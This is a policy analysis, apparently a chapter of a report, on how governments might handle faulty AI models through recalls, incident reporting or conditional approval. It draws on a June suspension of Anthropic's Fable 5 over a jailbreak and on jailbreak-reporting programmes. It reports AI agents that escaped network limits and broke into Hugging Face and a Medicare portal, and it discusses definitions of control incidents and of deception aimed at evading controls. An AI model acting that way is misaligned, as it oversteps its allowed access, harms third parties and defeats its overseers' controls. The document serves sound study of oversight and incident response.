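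These studies are better evidence about recalls under a settled standard than about orders issued without one, because neither measures the effect of an unpredictable rule. Krieger and colleagues chose the warnings partly because each concerned one drug and revealed nothing new about the FDA's standards. Device companies also knew in advance how a recall worked, unlike AI developers in June.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

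Repairing a hosted model is much easier than repairing a fleet of cars. A developer can update a safety classifier for everyone within hours, while carmakers completed only about 73% of repairs, on average, in recalls from 2024. But wireless updates have not sped up decisions about whether a defect exists. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in August 2021. Tesla recalled just over 2 million vehicles 28 months later, in December 2023, and repaired them with a wireless update, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because more crashes had occurred.

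A company that accepts something is wrong can fix it before filing a recall. Two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023. Waymo updated the software across its fleet by mid-January and filed the recall in February. The cars stayed in service, and the recall served mainly as a public record of the repair. A recall rule for hosted models could follow this pattern for most faults and require withdrawal only for those the developer can't repair quickly.

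Attackers are a bigger difficulty, because engineers can estimate how often a brake hose will fail but not how soon someone will find the next jailbreak. Regulators have nevertheless dealt with faults that matter only because of attackers. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that a nearby hacker could have reprogrammed. Each manufacturer had to fix the vulnerability that researchers had found, but didn't have to prove that no others remained.

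That precedent supports testing a repaired model against the reported jailbreak and close variants of it, and it counts against requiring guardrails that nobody can bypass. Carmakers must tell owners what is wrong with their cars, but that rule would need to change for AI models because describing a working jailbreak would teach people to use it. A developer should report the jailbreak to a regulator in confidence and publish the details after the repair.

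The lack of an agreed test for a defective model matters less than it might seem. Of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, 242 were for failing a federal standard. The other 649 were for safety defects, which range from loose bolts to faulty software and have no single test. NHTSA and the courts defined "safety defect" case by case. The FDA also uses precedent, and can give a new recall the same class as an earlier one for essentially the same defect. Regulators could build a similar record for AI models, but only if they published their findings, and the June letter contained none.

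Some medical device managers appear to hesitate to recall a device until they know the root cause of a fault, because waiting can reduce the cost, according to a behavioural study described in Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018). With an AI model, the wait could be indefinite, since developers often can't explain why a particular prompt gets past the safeguards. A recall criterion should therefore depend on whether someone can reproduce the failure, even if no one can explain it.

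Recalls in other industries differ most from AI recalls in scope. A car recall usually covers certain production dates, and a device recall often covers certain batches, so most customers keep a working product. Even when the FAA grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet, airlines had other aircraft. All users of a hosted model share the same version, so a regulator could not limit a recall to a faulty batch and would have to narrow it by function or by user.

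An AI recall rule would also need different terms for ending a recall. Class I device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and had formally ended by the time of GAO's review took an average of 632 business days, about two and a half years. Part of the delay came after the manufacturer had finished its work. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of that point but missed the target in 74% of cases, which its officials attributed to a shortage of staff. Device companies can often tolerate this delay because a corrected device may stay on the market while the paperwork is pending, but a developer couldn't if its model had to stay offline until an agency signed off. The rule would need a time limit on the agency's review as well as on the developer's repair, with the model returning to service if the agency misses its deadline.

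## Could incident reporting replace case-by-case recalls?

Recalls of cars and medical devices usually begin with a report from the manufacturer, and most of the products stay in use during the repair. A similar system could work for AI models. A developer would report a serious event or safeguard failure to a designated authority by a fixed deadline and explain how it planned to fix the fault. The authority would compare the report with those from other developers and check the repair. It would restrict the model only if the repair failed or took too long.

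Comparing reports matters because a single report shows only one developer's problem. If three developers reported within a month that the same technique gets past their classifiers, the authority would know that withdrawing one model would achieve little, and it could warn developers that hadn't noticed the weakness. This works only if the reports use the same terms. In November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a standard vocabulary for attack techniques to its general cyber incident form, partly to connect incidents that seem unrelated, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*.

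NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum are sharing information when they exchange jailbreaks. These exchanges may help them repair their models, but they don't give a government the facts it would need to decide on a restriction.

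### What developers must already report

The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that the AI Act does not specify, but the Act requires developers to report whether or not they sign the code. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
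|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents: harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
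| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
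| What is published | No duty to publish individual reports | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report by the new office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The thresholds for reporting incidents are high. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody had been hurt. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same breach was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) regards SB 53 as a critical first step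 but says California still has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

A jailbreak that has caused no harm would almost certainly not count as an incident under any of these laws. The EU definition requires one of the listed harms to have happened. California's law covers one kind of event in which nobody is hurt, but only if the model deceives its developer, which a jailbreak doesn't involve.

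The EU code covers safeguard failures less directly. A developer that has signed it must update its safety report on a model and send the update to the AI Office if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak might meet that test, but a narrow one probably wouldn't. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, also covered critical failures of a developer's controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Legislators can therefore require developers to report dangerous safeguard failures before anyone is hurt, though developers and officials would still argue about which failures are dangerous enough.

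### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, three US agencies, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. An executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so they call AI agents "SI agents", and the government's AI testing centre at NIST, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

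NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. For example, it is a control incident if an agent finds a hole in its network restrictions and reaches the internet, but probably a near-miss if staff discover the hole while the agent is still probing it.

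Neither definition requires anyone to be harmed, so the practices cover events like the Hugging Face breach much better than SB 53 does. But they leave out most jailbreaks, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A model that an attacker tricks into writing an exploit has followed an adversary's instructions.

The reporting practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, ask developers to:

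- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding;
- meet any legal duty to report, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, including what the agent did without permission and why;
- share information with the public where appropriate, which The Vanguard USA says developers should do as early as feasible.

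The agencies also say that before restarting an agent, the developer should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A recall standard for jailbreaks could use a similar test.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its agents reasonably. A plaintiff could then cite them even though no regulator enforces them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies wrote for developers and left out the organisations that developers' agents break into. The complaint is fair about preparation, since a hospital or a government department gets little advice on watching for such agents, but less fair about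 notice, because the practices ask developers to tell the victims.

### How jailbreaks reach developers

A developer can report only the jailbreaks it knows about, and outside researchers find many jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting them. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

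Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. xAI refers researchers to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of outside pressure after the June suspension, rather than because cyberattacks are a more serious risk than biological weapons.

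They also suspect that some other developers don't acknowledge reports because they fear lawsuits. Acknowledging a report adds to the record a developer may have to explain in court. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks for a similar reason, because the record could later help someone prove negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a repair. Each developer should publish the rubric it uses to grade jailbreaks, preferably with an appeal to an independent expert. Developers should also accept reports year-round and routinely share jailbreak data with each other.

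A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers a limited period to fix it before the researcher who found it could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process.

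A clearinghouse could do much of the comparing that a reporting system needs, and it could start without a new law. But it couldn't require a developer to fix anything, so a government would still need some power to act when a developer ignored a serious report.

### The June finding under a reporting rule

No existing reporting duty would have given Amazon a better way to tell the government about its finding than a phone call from its chief executive. The three laws require reports only from the developer, even when someone else finds the fault, and none of them covers a jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

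A broader rule that covered safeguard failures could have required Anthropic to file a report within 72 hours of hearing from Amazon. The authority could then have tested both sides' claims by trying the technique on other developers' models and on hard targets. Meanwhile, Anthropic could have built its new classifier, which it had ready within 18 days. If the authority had accepted the repair, Fable 5 would not have had to go offline.

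If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, waiting would have let users keep a valuable product at almost no risk, but if the officials were right, attackers could have used the technique for up to 18 days. The authority could have reduced that risk with a temporary restriction, such as having Opus 4.8 answer all requests to find or exploit software flaws until the repair was ready.

A reporting rule alone would not have prevented the June order, because the Commerce Secretary could still have sent his letter on the day the report arrived. Reporting can replace recalls only if the government also commits to giving developers time to fix the problem, except in emergencies, which it must justify. Without that commitment, a developer might reasonably worry that its own report would trigger a recall.

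### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

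OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

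OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. The company took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the second period. A 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day limit on 17 August, and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the last of these dates.

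The three laws might not have helped Australia, however. The breach injured nobody, so it probably fell below California's and New York's thresholds. Even a report filed on time would have gone to an office in Brussels, Sacramento or New York, which would then have had to pass it on to Australia. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting rules for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

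Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter. A rule could require early reports by counting the deadline from when a developer has good reason to suspect an incident, and by letting it file a short first report and add details later. The rule should also name one office to receive reports.

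A recall rule would not have helped here, because the public had never had access to the agent. Incident reporting can alert governments to dangers from models still in development, before developers decide whether to release them.

### Harm in progress and incidents nobody looks for

Even a 24-hour deadline is too slow for an attack that takes minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected within minutes that one of its agents had reached the internet on 20 September, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that agents' failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

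Supporters of reporting can answer that stopping an attack is a separate job from reporting it. The October practices ask developers to shut down the affected agent automatically, pause similar ones and report afterwards. That works if the developer has built the shutdown and is willing to use it. If the developer refuses, a government would still need the power to order an emergency recall. Reporting could make such recalls rarer but not replace them.

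A harder problem is that developers have no duty to report incidents they haven't found. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for possible incidents, so two days of searching cost as much as California's maximum fine for one violation. A company that doesn't search saves that money and has fewer embarrassing incidents to report.

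Starting the deadline at the incident would make this worse. OpenAI would have missed the deadline for nearly everything its review found, so the review would have exposed it to penalties. A deadline that runs from discovery avoids this problem but gives developers a reason not to read their logs. Adding a duty to monitor would remedy that. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state in August to make developers monitor models in training and testing for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have met that definition.

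Reports from other people would also make it riskier for a developer to stay silent. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a clearinghouse would add reports from outside researchers.

A safe harbour would limit how far a government or a plaintiff could use a report against the company that filed it. US aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within 10 days generally avoids a fine or suspension, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. AI developers have no comparable protection, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, may make them more cautious about reporting. The state says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators about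 more than 80. OpenAI said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

The allegations are unproven, but other companies can see that a fuller account to investigators became part of the case against OpenAI. Complete immunity would go too far, since a developer could confess to gross carelessness and escape the consequences. A narrower safe harbour would stop prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them build a case on other evidence. A developer that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection.

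Governments may also take years to put a reporting rule into effect. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The final rule was still under White House review in November 2026, according to MeriTalk, after companies objected to its scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. Frontier developers would probably raise the same objections. A delay of years could span many model releases, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only three months after Fable 5.

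## Could conditional approval replace case-by-case recalls?

Under conditional approval, a developer gets permission to release a model on stated conditions, and whoever gave the permission can narrow or withdraw it if a condition is not met. The trigger, the standard of evidence and the condition for return, which were all missing in June 2026, would then be set out in writing before the first customer used the model. A reporting rule, by contrast, takes effect only after someone has found a fault.

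### Five forms, from lightest to strictest

Some of these arrangements give an outsider no more than an early look at the model, while others let a regulator refuse a launch.

| Form | Who decides on release | Evidence | Time | If a condition later fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | The developer | Government tests | Up to 30 days under the US order of 2 June 2026 | Testers can advise the developer but can't overrule it |
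| Staged access | The developer, sometimes together with the government | Tests, plus the experience of the first users | 13 days for GPT-5.6 | The developer stops widening access or returns to the smaller group |
| Outside audit | The developer, who has an auditor's report | Records, interviews and tests | Often yearly, so it need not hold up a launch | The auditor reports the failure, and a board or regulator has to act |
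| Required safety case | A regulator or independent body | The developer's written argument and the evidence for it | As long as the review takes, unless a law caps it | The developer repairs the argument or restricts the model |
| Licence with conditions | A regulator | Whatever the licensing law demands | Set by law | The regulator narrows, suspends or revokes the licence |

Developers already routinely give the US government early access to their models. In May 2026 the government's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, having made similar ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so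 that testers can measure what the model itself can do. These tests show how bad a complete failure of the safeguards would be, but not how easily the safeguards fail, which was the disputed question in June. Testers therefore need the protected version as well.

Staged access becomes conditional approval only if someone states the conditions that must be met before the next group gets the model. Otherwise, the developer or an official expands access whenever they feel it is time.

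Audits tend to examine the company more than the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) supports this focus, arguing that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. California's SB 53 leans toward this approach. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose at each launch how far they were involved, but it doesn't have to hire any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

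Illinois's SB 315 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Like the other state laws, it doesn't appear to let an auditor stop a release. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

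The six companies that signed the White House accord in September met with officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with one broad claim, splits it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

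For Fable 5, the broad claim might be that releasing the model wouldn't significantly help attackers. Anthropic couldn't argue that the underlying model lacked the ability, so the case would have to rest on the safeguards, perhaps on four claims:

- the classifiers block almost all high-risk requests;
- getting past them costs more than most attackers would spend;
- monitoring catches most of the attackers who succeed;
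- Anthropic can repair a newly discovered gap within a set number of days.

This method does not require a model to resist every jailbreak. Amazon's report would have counted against the claim about cost, and a reviewer could have asked whether the other three claims were still enough. The method's weakness is that the developer writes the argument and picks the evidence. A reviewer can test what the developer included more easily than notice what it left out, and no evidence about classifiers covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

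Several people have proposed a power to refuse approval. Under Dario Amodei's June proposal for mandatory third-party testing, outside testers would supply the evidence and officials would decide whether to block a model, dividing work that a single agency might otherwise do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. Lawfare compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, and cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in reviewing a version. In November the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked for government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

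Any American licensing law would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because courts may treat some of a model's code or output as speech. Courts allow some permit schemes, mainly those with clear standards and quick review, so a vague licensing law would be at greater legal risk than a precise one.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

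The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins point out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. The public may therefore wait longer, and the order doesn't limit the time between the two releases.

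The order sets no standard that a model must pass. The label measures how capable a model is at hacking, not how well its safeguards work. The order doesn't specify what should happen if testers find a fault, and it doesn't mention withdrawing a deployed model. As written, it creates early access and some staged access, which falls well short of conditional approval.

Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could demand an export licence for Fable 5 without contradicting the order. A developer also can't sue over section 3(c), because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

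Lawyers noticed early that participation might not be voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray warned that such schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry takes part. The executive order contains no penalty for staying out, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expected that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. After the June order against Anthropic, developers had a much stronger reason to cooperate.

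### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government used staged access before its framework existed. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman discussed the request with Lutnick on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Techopedia's account is blunter and says Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against a public release without prior approval.

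The source gave GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason. OpenAI's tests had placed the model's strongest version, Sol, below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sol found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but didn't produce a working one. Officials were therefore ready to hold up a model that OpenAI's framework would have let the company release with sufficient safeguards.

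About 20 partners received the model on 26 June, after OpenAI submitted names and the government approved each partner by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose who the partners were or what kinds of organisation they represented. In its launch post, OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

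The Commerce Department approved a general launch of GPT-5.6 after further testing, according to an Axios report cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s powerful new model to launch publicly on July 9*. OpenAI released all three versions on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a back-and-forth with the administration and called the administration's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

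This went much better than the suspension of Fable 5. Nobody lost a model they depended on, and the general public waited 13 days. The government may not have caused all of that delay, because OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch.

What OpenAI had to do to be cleared is as unclear as what Anthropic had to do, since neither side published the changes or the tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day the preview began, claims that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a Mythos-level model. If that is right, officials were still working out the test when OpenAI passed it.

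### What the agencies had built by August

A White House official said the AI model evaluation framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to The Next Web. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, but the White House decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through a draft on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

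It was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders know little about its scope. According to Semafor's *View*, people familiar with the plans told Politico that it would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could interfere with testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

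The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how the agencies have used the framework. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but that was in July, before the framework was finished. It is unclear whether the government tests that OpenAI planned for GPT-6 Astra took place under the framework, or whether anyone has used the framework to tell a developer to change or delay a model.

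Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy. He argues that there isn't much to hide yet, since nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private. This is a fair defence of early access, but it is much weaker once officials also influence who may launch and when, because a company can't comply with a rule it hasn't seen. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies now face a lawsuit over the framework and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has criticised it.

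### The June finding under a conditional approval

Suppose Fable 5 had launched on 9 June under an approval with one condition about hacking: no known technique may get the model to find or exploit flaws that other widely available models can't. Testers would measure this on hard targets agreed before launch. They would have three days to check a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic would have another 21 days to fix a confirmed failure. These deadlines are invented, but a real approval would need to set deadlines too.

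| Date | If the technique fails on the hard targets | If it works on them |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | The government hears of Amazon's finding; CAISI and Anthropic get the full report | The same |
| By 14 June | The condition still holds, and Fable 5 stays fully available | The condition has failed, and Opus 4.8 answers all requests to find or exploit flaws |
| By 5 July | Anthropic closes the gap in its own time | Anthropic delivers a repair, and CAISI tries the technique and close variants on it |
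| Afterwards | No further action | Full service returns if the repair passes; otherwise the government narrows or suspends the approval |

Anthropic had its new classifier ready by 30 June, five days before this deadline. Techopedia reports that CAISI verified how well the classifier blocked the technique, so the final check seems to have happened in some form. Even if the officials were right about the jailbreak, programmers would have lost only the model's help with some security work, for a little over two weeks.

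Access by foreigners, including the suspected Chinese use of Mythos, would need its own condition. An approval for Mythos 5 could have named the organisations allowed to use it and required Anthropic to cut off any that failed vetting. The government's list of 26 June came close to this, and the government could have started with such a list. Separate conditions would also have forced officials to state which concern they were acting on, so Anthropic would have known what to fix.

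The condition is harder to write than it looks in the table. It would have to specify a date for the comparison with "widely available models", as a severity scale would. The parties might also disagree about whether a target is hard, but they would have that argument before launch, with no outage under way and no 90-minute deadline.

Approvals can also cover only the faults that someone foresaw. Nobody would have thought to include a condition about flattery in an approval for GPT-4o. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased one, for which a government would have had no approval to withdraw. So conditional approval could replace recalls in the ordinary case, where someone finds a gap in a known safeguard, while a government kept an emergency power for other cases. Like a reporting rule, an approval would protect developers only if the government also gave up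 export-control letters, as the FRONTIER Act appears to require.

### Objections to approval before release

An obvious drawback of conditional approval is delay. Levi and colleagues advise customers to prepare for later launches because a review may add to development time. A developer that used the full 30 days and then limited access to trusted partners for as long as OpenAI did would release the model publicly 43 days after handing it over. Part of that time can overlap with the developer's own testing. A law could also treat a missed deadline as approval, but the public would then bear the risk when testers are short of staff.

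Political favour is a more serious problem, and approval makes it worse in one respect. Officials rarely get the chance to recall a model, but under an approval system every launch would need their consent, which would give them constant leverage over every developer. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was already creating "a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration on AI, complained that the informal regime had no consistent rules.

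Published criteria would remove some of this danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable, and asks for public thresholds, time limits and accountability. She points to export controls on encryption, for which the government spent decades publishing the key lengths that triggered a review while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning any secrets. A cyber benchmark could work the same way, with a public screen that developers use to find out whether they face review, followed by classified tests.

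Dividing the work among more than one body would also help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since none exist. Hassabis's standards body would keep politicians further from launch decisions. But AI companies would fund it, and as Lawfare observes, allied countries may be reluctant to accept an American body funded this way as an international authority.

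There may not be enough qualified testers. Forty evaluations is a good number for early access, where testers can choose what to examine and stop when time runs out, but a required review means checking every condition for every covered model, and again after each repair. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. They have secure buildings, experience in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Adding them would take extra time and resources, which the Federation considers manageable. There would still be a shortage of testers in areas other than hacking, because laboratories that work mainly for the military may know much less about subjects such as how a model behaves when pursuing a task on its own.

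Small companies have two complaints, one from developers and one from customers. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the framework, so large companies know rules that their smaller competitors have to guess. Publishing the framework would fix that. Customers may also have to wait longer for new models, because Ropes & Gray expect that the choice of trusted partners could create a tier of companies that always get the best models first. A two-week head start for 20 organisations probably did little harm, but several months would be a real advantage, especially if the partners competed with the companies still waiting. An approval could limit early access to defensive work and cap how long it lasts.

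The cost of the review should burden small developers less than they fear, provided the threshold depends on a model's ability, because few of them train models nearly as capable as Mythos. A small developer that did reach that level would have a harder time than OpenAI, which could use 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own system before the preview.

Nobody can fully recall an open-weight model, so conditional approval becomes a single yes-or-no decision. A government would have to either reject open-weight models more often than hosted models with the same abilities or accept that its conditions on them end at release.

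Foreign models are mostly outside the scheme. If Politico's sources are right, the framework covers only American developers, and Ropes & Gray doubts that others would want to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. A Chinese developer could release an equally capable model while an American one waited for clearance. One reply is that review is useful mainly for models that can do something new. If an American model is the first to find a certain kind of flaw, trusted partners can use the waiting period to find and patch such flaws in their own systems before any comparable model is public. Waiting gains nothing when a foreign model already offers the same abilities to everyone, so an approval scheme should clear the American model quickly in that case.

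## Would uniform recall criteria slow releases?

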